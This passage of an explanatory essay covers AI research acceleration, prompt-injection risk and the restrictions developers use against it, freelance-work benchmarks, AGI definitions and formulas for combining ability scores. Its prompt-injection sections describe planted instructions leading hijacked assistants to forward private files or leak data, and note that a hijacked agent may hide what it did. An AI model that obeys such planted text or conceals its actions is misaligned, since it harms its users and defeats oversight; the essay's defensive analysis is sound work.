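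Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less of the credit. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

The two inputs to research progress are labour (L), whether by people or AI, and the computing power available for experiments (C). Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to buy more computing power for them. Doubling both inputs would double progress, but only 55% of that gain, on a multiplicative scale, would come from labour. Allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. Half of a doubling is a factor of about 1.4, less than the AI Futures Project's 1.7. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training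 as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing power used for experiments.

If he is right, further acceleration depends on how fast AI companies can keep adding computers. Kwa estimates that their computing power is growing about threefold a year, which would raise software progress by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6, even if labour stayed the same. The research group Epoch AI expects this growth to become harder to sustain. The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's total supply of AI computing power because they started with a small share of it. As their share rises, they will depend more on how quickly manufacturers can expand production.

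A shortage of computing power would also make the weakness in judgement matter more. If an AI system can write a thousand experiments in an afternoon but the company can run only fifty, the extra experiments are of little use unless the system can tell which fifty to run. If AI became better at choosing, researchers would learn more from each experiment and make faster progress with the same computers.

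## Do unresolved vulnerabilities stop AI systems from being used?

More than a billion people use AI, although no developer can guarantee that a model will ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. The risk of these attacks, known as prompt injection, does limit how much people let AI do without supervision. A company might let an assistant summarise its staff's email but not send any. How much less useful this makes the assistant depends on how much of the work needs the forbidden action, and whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how much harm a hijacked assistant could do.

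### What developers restrict

The mildest restriction is to show the user what an assistant is about to do and ask her to confirm it before the assistant sends an email, buys something or deletes a file. If instructions in a stranger's email lead the assistant to try to forward her tax documents, she can refuse. But she can no longer leave it to work alone. If it needs her approval for each of 40 replies, it can't clear her inbox overnight. She also has to read each request carefully, and people who approve dozens of harmless ones may stop reading them.

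A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment. A hijacked coding agent inside one can ruin its own copy of a project but can't touch the rest of the user's computer. The restriction also keeps the agent from doing jobs that require access outside the sandbox, such as updating a live website. And the sandbox doesn't protect a user who runs the agent's code outside it without checking the code first.

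Developers also limit internet access to make it harder to send stolen data out. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, can use the network only if a developer grants it access, and the developer can restrict it to a list of approved sites. An agent that can reach only a few documentation sites will have difficulty sending a company's code to a stranger, but it also can't look up an error message on a forum that isn't on the list.

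The strictest of these settings is Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the features the mode limits or turns off, including live web access, Agent Mode, Deep Research, file downloads and live connections to other apps. ChatGPT can still browse, but only stored copies of pages. Opening a live page can leak data, because the request goes to the site's owner and a hijacked model could put private information in it. In Lockdown Mode, therefore, no such request leaves OpenAI's network. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so it holds even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. The model could still follow a planted instruction in a stored page and give the user a wrong answer.

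With live connections off, ChatGPT can't open a user's inbox to summarise it, so she would have to paste in the emails herself. Administrators of company accounts can keep chosen apps, or chosen actions within an app, switched on, which restores some of the lost tasks and some of the risk.

OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. It puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, such as Codex's network access, and lets users decide whether to use them. OpenAI concedes in *Elevated Risk labels* that the industry hasn't fully dealt with the risks of some network features, "especially prompt injections", but it released these features with a warning instead of waiting for a solution.

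### When is a low success rate tolerable?

Suppose a company's help desk uses an agent that reads 10,000 items from outside each day, mostly customers' messages. One item in 1,000 is hostile, and 0.2% of the hostile ones succeed in hijacking the agent. These inputs are illustrative. (The 0.2% matches the rate for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's July benchmark, but a benchmark doesn't measure ordinary use.) The expected number of compromises a year is

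365 × 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.002 = 7.3

or about one every 50 days. Whether the company can live with that depends on what the agent is able to do. The table keeps the same hostile share and success rate throughout, and the costs are again made up.

| Agent | Outside items a day | Compromises a year | Cost of each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk, can only sort messages | 10,000 | 7.3 | $20 | $146 |
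| Help desk, can also issue refunds | 10,000 | 7.3 | $5,000 | $36,500 |
| Help desk, can also export customer records | 10,000 | 7.3 | $2 million | $14.6 million |
| One person's email assistant | 100 | 0.073 | $500 | $36.50 |
| A million such assistants | 100 million | 73,000 | $500 | $36.5 million |

If the help desk agent saves $200,000 a year in staff time, it is worth using as long as the average compromise costs less than about $27,000. The company could therefore let it issue refunds but not export customer records. Removing the export function cuts the expected loss by a factor of 400. To get the same reduction through training, a developer would have to make attacks 400 times less likely to succeed.

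The last two rows show how a user and a provider can reasonably disagree about the same product. The provider can expect 200 compromises a day across all its users, but a single user can expect one in about 14 years and may well accept that risk in return for an assistant that handles her email.

The calculation is simplified, because both the share of hostile items and the success rate depend on the attackers. Attackers will write more hostile items once agents control something worth stealing. If one item in 100 were hostile, the help desk would have 73 compromises a year. In Anthropic's September test of Fable 5.1 against the stronger trained attacker, 12.8% of attempts succeeded despite the probes. At that rate the help desk would have about 470 compromises a year, though few people who write to a help desk will have practised attacking a copy of it.

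Compromises will also come in bursts, because attackers reuse whatever works. The provider might see almost none for months and then have tens of thousands of victims in a day. This makes an average loss of $36.5 million a year much harder to plan for than if it came in small, regular amounts.

### Why are so few attacks on record?

In August 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, ranked prompt injection as the biggest risk for applications built on language models for the third year running. Yet prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026). This was possible because OWASP gave practitioners' votes about 75% of the weight and incident data about 25%, as Cyber Security News reports. The data came from 7,714 incidents,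 of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

Prompt injection's first place therefore mostly reflects practitioners' concerns. OWASP ranks misinformation only seventh, though it counts it among the top risks by number of incidents. Misinformation here means wrong or misleading output that looks credible enough to act on. On this evidence, ordinary unreliability has caused more recorded incidents than prompt injection.

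OWASP explains the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the count is low partly because companies spend money on defenses. Restricting what an assistant can do would also lower the count, because someone who hijacks an assistant that can't send anything gains very little, and there may be no incident to record.

Another possibility is that few criminals have bothered to attack agents. Tricking a person with a fake invoice is easy and still works, while attacking an agent means guessing what software the victim uses and what it can do. This would also explain why agents do so much worse in competitions with prize money.

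Under-reporting must account for some of the gap. A hijacked agent may hide what it did, leaving its user unaware that there is anything to report. Other cases could be recorded under a different category. Someone who finds leaked data but not the prompt injection that caused the leak might file it under "sensitive information disclosure", OWASP's second-ranked risk.

Some of the better-documented cases come from people who were looking for flaws. In June 2025 Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let an outsider extract a company's internal data by sending an email, without anyone clicking on anything. The security company Aim Security found the flaw, and Microsoft said no customers were affected. The hijacking of the vending machine agent in OpenAI's office was also a test.

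These explanations lead to different forecasts. If criminals haven't bothered yet, incidents could rise quickly once agents routinely handle money. If restrictions are keeping the count low, it will rise as companies relax them. Practitioners seem to expect trouble from this, since "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third in its ranking in 2026. Public data aren't yet sufficient to determine how much each explanation contributes. Either way, a small number of incidents among restricted systems is poor evidence that the restrictions are unnecessary.

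### Can AI do whole jobs?

An agent may be unable to do a job even if nobody attacks it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure how well agents do real freelance work. It contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took professionals over 6,000 hours in total and cost more than $140,000. That is about 25 hours and $580 per project. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human judges then decide whether a client would find it at least as good as the professional's.

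When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. By the middle of 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that rise came from a better setup, which included a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it improved. Hinchcliffe (2026) notes in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this latest gain alone shows that the model can do things that were previously impossible, although he finds it no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

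On software tasks, models tend to fail more often as the work takes people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in these results. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A client therefore can't use the time a project would take a person to guess whether AI will manage it.

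She also can't leave the checking to another AI system. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human judgments of older models. It passed far too many projects from newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's when people accepted 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included an attractive AI-generated image of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the model, which current agents do badly.

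Even an agent that fails most of the time can be worth trying first. Suppose an attempt costs $150, which was the Center for AI Safety's spending limit for Fable 5, and the client spends $50 worth of her time checking the result. If the work isn't good enough, she hires a professional for $580. With a success rate of p, her average cost is

150 + 50 + (1 − p) × 580

At a 15.8% success rate, this comes to about $690, so she should go straight to the professional. At 41.3% it comes to about $540, and she should try the agent first. The break-even point is about 34%. A model can therefore go from useless to useful for a client while still failing on most projects, provided she can recognise a failure.

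This doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*) point out that the projects in the index are well defined and fairly self-contained, while a profession also includes work that isn't. Their employer, Epoch AI, tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where a model has to gather the context itself. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

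The index also doesn't test agents against attackers. The files come from the client, and nobody has planted anything malicious in them. The scores therefore measure what agents can do when they can trust the person they work for, as they can in much freelance work but not at a help desk.

### Institutions or capability?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. Their main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but every drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. In the O-ring model, the weak step here is outside the AI system, so improving the system further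 does little to speed up the whole process.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who stop at naming the bottleneck and people who assume that superintelligence will remove it. They would ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by testing more in computer simulations. They also think some resistance is a mistake, such as opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

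Safety problems are one of the main reasons organisations adopt AI slowly, so unresolved vulnerabilities and slow adoption are partly the same bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor made this connection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that in many fields the use of a technology lags decades behind its invention. They described a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had looked accurate in its developer's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that were slow to adopt it were right to be. A bank is similarly sensible to refuse an agent access to its payment system until someone can limit the damage from prompt injection.

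Kapoor and colleagues' case is weaker where it rests on what AI can't do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading agents. But those agents predate Fable 5.2. Scores on the Remote Labor Index also rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, even though most of its projects are hard to grade automatically.

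Others expect some sectors to change long before the rest. Hinchcliffe argues that AI is altering the economics of tasks much faster than institutions can create new work or train people for it. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that AI's impact is already very uneven across the economy. They expect it to become more uneven, partly because many tasks don't justify paying for the strongest models. Their benchmark focuses on fields where they think those models matter most, such as chip design and finance, and leaves out government and real estate.

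Freelancing is the clearest example of early change. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% for the work most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the hourly rate became a better one. But OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for projects related to AI.

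Freelance work has few of the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues describe. A client who wants a logo can try an AI model first without anyone's permission, writes the instructions herself and can reject the result. A hospital has regulators, patients who can't easily judge the advice they get, and records from many outside sources. Both views can therefore be right about different sectors. A vulnerability such as prompt injection widens the difference between those sectors because it matters most where a system reads strangers' text and acts on it.

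The Upwork data also end too early to show what more capable agents will do. In March 2026 the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, so hardly any of the 7% fall can have come from agents completing whole projects. More likely, clients used chatbots to do small jobs themselves. If institutions limit the pace of adoption even in freelancing, demand should change only gradually after the jump to 41.3%. A sharp fall in demand during 2027 would suggest that lack of capability had been the main obstacle.

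## Can a system with a serious weakness count as generally intelligent?

Whether an AI system that is easy to manipulate is generally intelligent depends largely on the definition of AGI, and the best-known definitions disagree. This weakness alone seems a poor reason to say it isn't, because people fall for tricks too, though never learning from those tricks would be a better reason. A bank that keeps an AI agent away from its payment system doesn't have to settle the question, because it is judging how much damage a hijacked agent could do.

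### One system under five definitions

Suppose a company builds a system that outperforms 95% of skilled adults at nearly every cognitive task, including learning new skills. It has one serious weakness, prompt injection, which the company has tried and failed to fix. A stranger whose text the system reads can usually make it follow their instructions within a few tries.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank AI systems by comparing them with skilled adults. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile. The imagined system would be an Expert AGI, since it has to meet the standard only on most tasks. The researchers expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%.

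However, they also write that finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't is enough to deny the system a level. They would overlook failures too specialised or unusual to matter in practice, but hijacking by email does matter. The case for calling the system an Expert AGI is therefore weaker than it first looks.

The 2023 framework judges what a system could do and sets aside legal and safety obstacles to using it, so the imagined system wouldn't be marked down if people were afraid to use it. The framework has a separate scale for autonomy, on which the highest level requires a system to act safely without continuous human oversight. The imagined system could therefore be an Expert AGI even if it were unsafe to leave unsupervised.

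In January 2026, Morris and colleagues put more emphasis on the weakest abilities, treating a system's AGI level as the floor of its general capability. The imagined system is still an Expert AGI if the chosen set of abilities leaves out resistance to attack, but it has a very low floor if the set includes it, however good the system is at everything else. They don't settle on one set, but suggest building it from cognitive abilities, practical skills or the work people use AI for. One of their examples is a model with low resistance to jailbreaking, so they would presumably accept resistance to prompt injection as well. They also think a very uneven system could transform society long before its floor reached AGI.

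Hendrycks and colleagues use an average instead. They compare AI with a well-educated adult in ten domains, including memory, mathematics and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. None of the domains covers resistance to manipulation, so the imagined system could score 100%, the threshold for AGI, and still be easy to hijack.

Although the total score is an average, a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every domain, so strengths in one can't make up for weaknesses in another. Abilities outside the listed domains don't affect the score. If resistance to manipulation were added as an eleventh domain with equal weight, a system that scored zero on it and full marks on the other ten would total 91% and no longer count as AGI.

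OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Even if a third of valuable work meant reading strangers' text and acting on it, the imagined system could still qualify on "most" by outperforming people at the other two thirds. It would have more trouble qualifying as "highly autonomous", because a system that needs a person to approve its actions isn't very autonomous. Whether it meets the definition depends on how much valuable work it could do unsupervised in places where attackers can't reach it.

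OpenAI has since been less specific. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but doesn't define AGI. According to a press report that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. By that standard, prompt injection would matter only if it drove away enough customers to keep profit below that amount. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent.

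François Chollet's definition is the hardest for the imagined system to meet. He wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, in December 2024, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. An attacker who studies the system can create such a task by writing an email that an ordinary human assistant would ignore but the system will obey. As long as attackers can do this, the system isn't AGI by Chollet's definition.

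The definition may even be too strict, depending on what "easy for people" means. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people who tried the private puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. In the second version, a puzzle counted as solvable by people if at least two out of as many as ten people solved it. By that standard, resisting a scam that fooled eight out of ten office workers would count as something people can do, so an AI system could be harder to fool than most people and still not qualify as AGI.

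GPT-6.2 now scores above 95% on all three versions of Chollet's tests, though on the third only with OpenAI's memory features, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. This doesn't make GPT-6.2 an AGI, because Chollet never treated passing his tests as sufficient. Lukas Donkers, who helped develop the third version, likewise said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving a test doesn't establish AGI, even though an unsolved test is strong evidence against it. Evidence against AGI now has to come from other tasks, such as the easy questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam that the best models still sometimes get wrong.

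In April 2025, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick proposed a much looser standard, suggesting that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly be called "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that it often took human expertise to work out where they could help. The imagined system easily qualifies, since the term allows for serious weaknesses. But Mollick proposed the term for o3, which scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so we can infer little from it about what a system can't do. He also said he didn't know whether the two models were AGI, given the problems with defining it.

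Some psychologists reject the question. Alison Gopnik, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some abilities conflict. For example, a system that follows instructions readily may be worse at ignoring the ones it shouldn't follow. If Gopnik is right, it makes more sense to ask which tasks a system can do than whether it is generally intelligent.

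### Is resisting manipulation a capability?

Several of these answers depend on whether resistance to manipulation belongs on a list of cognitive abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of human test results to see which scores rise and fall together. This method can find only abilities that the tests measured, and examiners rarely try to manipulate the people they test. The list's omission of resistance to manipulation is therefore only weak evidence that this resistance isn't part of intelligence.

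A newer framework from Google DeepMind comes closer to including it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties and proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. According to the paper, a system that lags behind people in any one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence.

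Resistance to manipulation seems to fit most naturally under social cognition. Burnell and colleagues include under it reading social cues, reasoning about other people's intentions, cooperating and negotiating. They also include deception and persuasion, but only as things a system does to others. They list no separate ability to notice when someone is trying to deceive the system.

The ability to judge where a piece of information came from, which Burnell and colleagues call "source judgments", is more relevant. It is part of metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. A model that obeys a stranger's email as if it were the user's request has arguably failed at this. Other faculties would also help a model resist an attack, including sticking to a goal, suppressing habitual responses and ignoring irrelevant information.

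The framework covers many of the abilities needed to resist hijacking. The imagined system could pass ordinary tests of all these abilities and still be easy to hijack, because the distractions in such tests aren't usually written to exploit a particular system. If the tests of source judgment included text written by attackers, the system would do badly and, by Burnell and colleagues' standard, fail to match human generality.

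Burnell and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do (its propensities). Vulnerability to prompt injection might be a propensity. A model may recognise a planted instruction when asked about it, yet follow it during a task. OpenAI reports that training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks left its ordinary capabilities unchanged, which also suggests that resistance is partly separate from those capabilities.

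On the other hand, completing the user's task despite hostile text is an ability, like beating a strong opponent at chess. This description seems to fit the imagined system better, because its developer has already tried to make it resist, and a tendency that nobody can train out of a system is hard to distinguish from an inability.

Software such as CaMeL, which limits what a hijacked model can do, makes the question harder. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, so effective protection would count in its favour. But Chollet argues, according to The Decoder, that a general intelligence should solve any new task independently, without special help that people don't need. A protection that worked for every task might satisfy him too, but CaMeL blocks some legitimate tasks as well as attacks. A system that was safe only because it couldn't follow emailed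 setup instructions would have a capability gap instead of a vulnerability.

### People fall for scams too

A weakness that others can exploit doesn't by itself rule out general intelligence. People are generally intelligent even though fraudsters trick some of them into handing over their savings and some optical illusions fool nearly everyone. Morris and colleagues made a similar point in 2023, arguing that an AGI probably wouldn't need to pass every test because individual people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. But AI systems differ from people in ways that might make their weaknesses matter more.

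An attack that works on one copy of a model may work on millions of others. This makes the model more dangerous, but it doesn't make any copy less intelligent. If someone made a million exact copies of a person, a scam that fooled one would probably fool the rest, but each would still be as intelligent as the original.

Attackers can also make many attempts with little effort. They can try 200 versions of an email on a model that remembers none of the earlier ones, whereas a bank clerk would become suspicious after a few odd phone calls. If the clerk forgot each call, a fraudster who called 200 times might well find a story that worked. A high success rate after hundreds of attempts is therefore poor evidence that models are more gullible than people.

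A fair comparison would give people and models the same task under the same conditions, as Burnell and colleagues recommend for human baselines in general. For example, both could handle an inbox containing some hostile emails, with one attempt per email. Some of the hostile emails would have to be written to fool people and others to fool models, because each group would probably do better on attacks designed for the other.

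The most important difference is that people learn from scams. Someone who has paid a fake invoice will probably check the next one. A model that obeys a planted instruction once is just as likely to obey it again, unless the surrounding software stores a warning or the developer retrains the model. This matters because most serious accounts of general intelligence include learning. Burnell and colleagues write that truly adaptive AI should keep acquiring and retaining knowledge and skills.

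One possible reply is that people don't always learn either. Some fall for the same kind of scam twice, and an optical illusion about the lengths of two lines looks just as convincing to someone who knows how it works. But that person can check the lengths with a ruler. Another reply is that developers learn from attacks and build models that resist them better. They do, but this reply credits the AI system with something its developers did.

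The imagined system can learn new skills, so it should be able to learn to recognise an attack that has already worked on it. If it can't, that gap in its ability to learn is a good reason to doubt that it is generally intelligent. If attackers succeed only by inventing new tricks, it is vulnerable in much the same way a person is.

### Does a weakness show shallow understanding?

A weakness might also count against general intelligence by showing that a system doesn't understand what it seems to understand. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes this kind of argument in a June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, citing AI systems' strange errors, inconsistency and susceptibility to manipulative prompts. She thinks their unhumanlike errors and failures to generalise show that whatever internal models of the world they have are "not like ours". Chollet drew a similar conclusion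 from o3's failures on very easy tasks.

Mitchell also worries that AI systems can get the right answer for the wrong reason. In 2018, researchers described a neural network that was very accurate at classifying skin lesions as benign or malignant. It relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. Its accuracy score alone couldn't have revealed this. In another of Mitchell's examples, GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended but much worse on later ones. This suggests that its training data included the earlier problems or very similar ones.

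Mollick treats failures as more isolated. In a passage quoted in asator's *Ist ChatGPT o3 schon klüger als wir alle?*, he writes that an AI model's frequent mistakes on one brainteaser don't cancel out its ability to solve much harder ones. On this view, a weakness may be as unrelated to a model's other abilities as colour blindness is to a person's understanding of physics.

A list of successes and failures can't settle this disagreement, because each side can explain the other's examples. Mitchell recommends control experiments like those psychologists use to study babies and animals. In the skin lesion case, researchers could remove the rulers from the photographs and test the network again. A collapse in accuracy would show that the network had relied on the rulers and learned little about lesions.

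A similar experiment could help explain prompt injection. Researchers could show a model a hostile email and ask who wrote each part and whether the user would want the assistant to follow the email's instructions. If the model answers correctly but obeys the same email during a task, it understands the situation but doesn't act on that understanding. If it can't answer these questions, which a teenager would find easy, the deeper problem is probably that it doesn't understand the situation.

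Researchers could also test related abilities. If the model has a shallow grasp of who is speaking to whom, it should make mistakes elsewhere, such as confusing the speakers in a court transcript, and training it on one kind of attack should help little against others. If the defect is local, the model should follow the transcript without trouble, and a little training should help against attacks it hasn't seen.

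On balance, the evidence suggests that vulnerability to prompt injection is a local defect. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers hijacked Claude Mythos 5 far more often than the less capable Sonnet 5, which would be odd if hijacking mainly reflected poor general understanding. The vulnerability also has a fairly specific cause: the model receives instructions and outside content in a single stream. A person who heard her employer's orders and strangers' remarks in the same voice might confuse them too. But GPT-5.6 resisted only about 50% to 89% of the attacks that OpenAI had held back from its training, so its training only partly generalized to new attacks, which gives some support to Mitchell's view.

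AI systems' internal models could differ from ours, as she concludes, without being shallow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find in November 2026 can't have come from its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. A mathematician guided Claude for months, but it is still hard to attribute Claude's contribution to shallow understanding. Claude could still have a poor understanding of something else, such as what a stranger is trying to achieve with an email.

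Mitchell observes that an AI system's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at similar ones. If so, its failure at a task should be an equally poor guide. When a person can't count the mugs in a picture, we can reasonably doubt her ability to do many other things, but we can infer much less from the same mistake by an AI model.

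## How should uneven abilities be combined into one score?

The formula used to combine a system's abilities determines how much a weakness counts. On the same test results, GPT-5 scores 58% under a formula that lets strengths make up for weaknesses and 0% under a strict one that doesn't. Strict formulas also depend on technical choices unrelated to AI, such as which tiny number replaces a zero. Publishing the average alongside the lowest individual scores is more informative than publishing any single total.

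### Ten scores for two models

The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is an average of these ten domains, each marked out of 10.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
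| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** |

The 30-point rise came from seven domains, while the scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory didn't change. Each domain is capped at 10 points, and GPT-5 already has all 10 for mathematics, so further progress in mathematics wouldn't raise its score.

These scores are now out of date, and nobody appears to have published any for newer models. One reason may be that somebody has to assess each ability by hand. The framework's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still relied on the original table. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, could only guess that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, but not reach 100% in every domain. In Khoja and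 Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who helped develop the framework, forecast a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

### From an average to the weakest link

An average is compensatory, which means that a high score on one ability can offset a low score on another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then look general while failing completely at something essential, such as memory. He replaces the average with a family of formulas called generalised means:

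M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities. The lower the exponent p, the less strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another.

| p | Name | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | 50% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18% |
| −∞ | Minimum | 10% |

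At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, replaces it. If a system has the same score on every ability, its combined score equals that score for any p.

Apart from the weights, this is the formula that Jones and Tonetti use for weak links in the economy, with p = (σ − 1)/σ. Their σ of 0.3 corresponds to a p of about −2.3, which penalizes low scores more than the harmonic mean does. But their σ measures how easily tasks replace one another in production, so we can't use it to choose p for a set of test scores.

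Fourati applied the family to GPT-5's ten scores and got 58% at p = 1, 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0, and 0% at p = −0.5 and p = −1. To avoid choosing one value of p, he also averaged the result over the range from −1 to 1. This integrated score was 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

(His ordinary average is 58% rather than 57%, apparently because he entered GPT-5's working memory as 50% instead of 40%. The difference hardly affects the other results, and the calculations below use his figure.)

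### The number that replaces zero

GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, and multiplying anything by zero gives zero, so its geometric mean should be 0% rather than 16%. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a floor of one in a million. With scores written as fractions, GPT-5's other nine multiply to about 0.0091. Multiplying by the floor and taking the tenth root gives

(0.0091 × 0.000001)^(1/10) ≈ 0.157

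or about 16%. A different floor gives a different answer:

| Formula | Floor of one in a thousand | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 31% | 16% | 8% |
| Harmonic mean | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Integrated score | 29% | 24% | 23% |

Making the floor a thousand times smaller halves the geometric mean, because the tenth root of 1,000 is almost exactly 2, even though GPT-5 itself hasn't changed. The result also depends on the units. Fourati defines the scores as running from 0 to 100, and on that scale a floor of one millionth would produce about 10%. His published 16% fits only a scale from 0 to 1.

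He suggests thinking of the floor as the least competence a test could detect, but no realistic test could detect one success in a million attempts. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate was below one in a million, researchers would need to see it fail about three million times in a row. Three hundred failures in a row would support a floor of 1%, which would put GPT-5's geometric mean at 39%. The zero was not that precise either, since Hendrycks and colleagues meant only that GPT-5 had no appreciable ability to store new memories.

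The geometric mean is therefore most sensitive to differences too small for anyone to measure or notice. Raising memory storage from one in a million to 1% adds 23 points to GPT-5's score. Raising it from 1% to 30%, which users would certainly notice, adds only 16. Fourati imagines a "GPT-6" with 30% on memory storage and concludes that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can greatly improve the whole. Under the geometric mean, most of that improvement would come from memory storage no longer being at zero.

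The integrated score is steadier but has a similar problem. GPT-5 averages about 46% for values of p between 0 and 1, and about 1% for values between −1 and 0. The 24% lies midway between these two very different results, so it mostly reflects Fourati's decision to give lenient and strict formulas equal weight.

He also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 Pro scored a similar 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. One similar number is weak support, and the match probably wouldn't have lasted, since the best models now score above 95% on those puzzles. A model with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would have an integrated score of only 38%, below that of a system scoring 40% at everything, though few people would prefer the second system for most work.

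### How the list of abilities is divided

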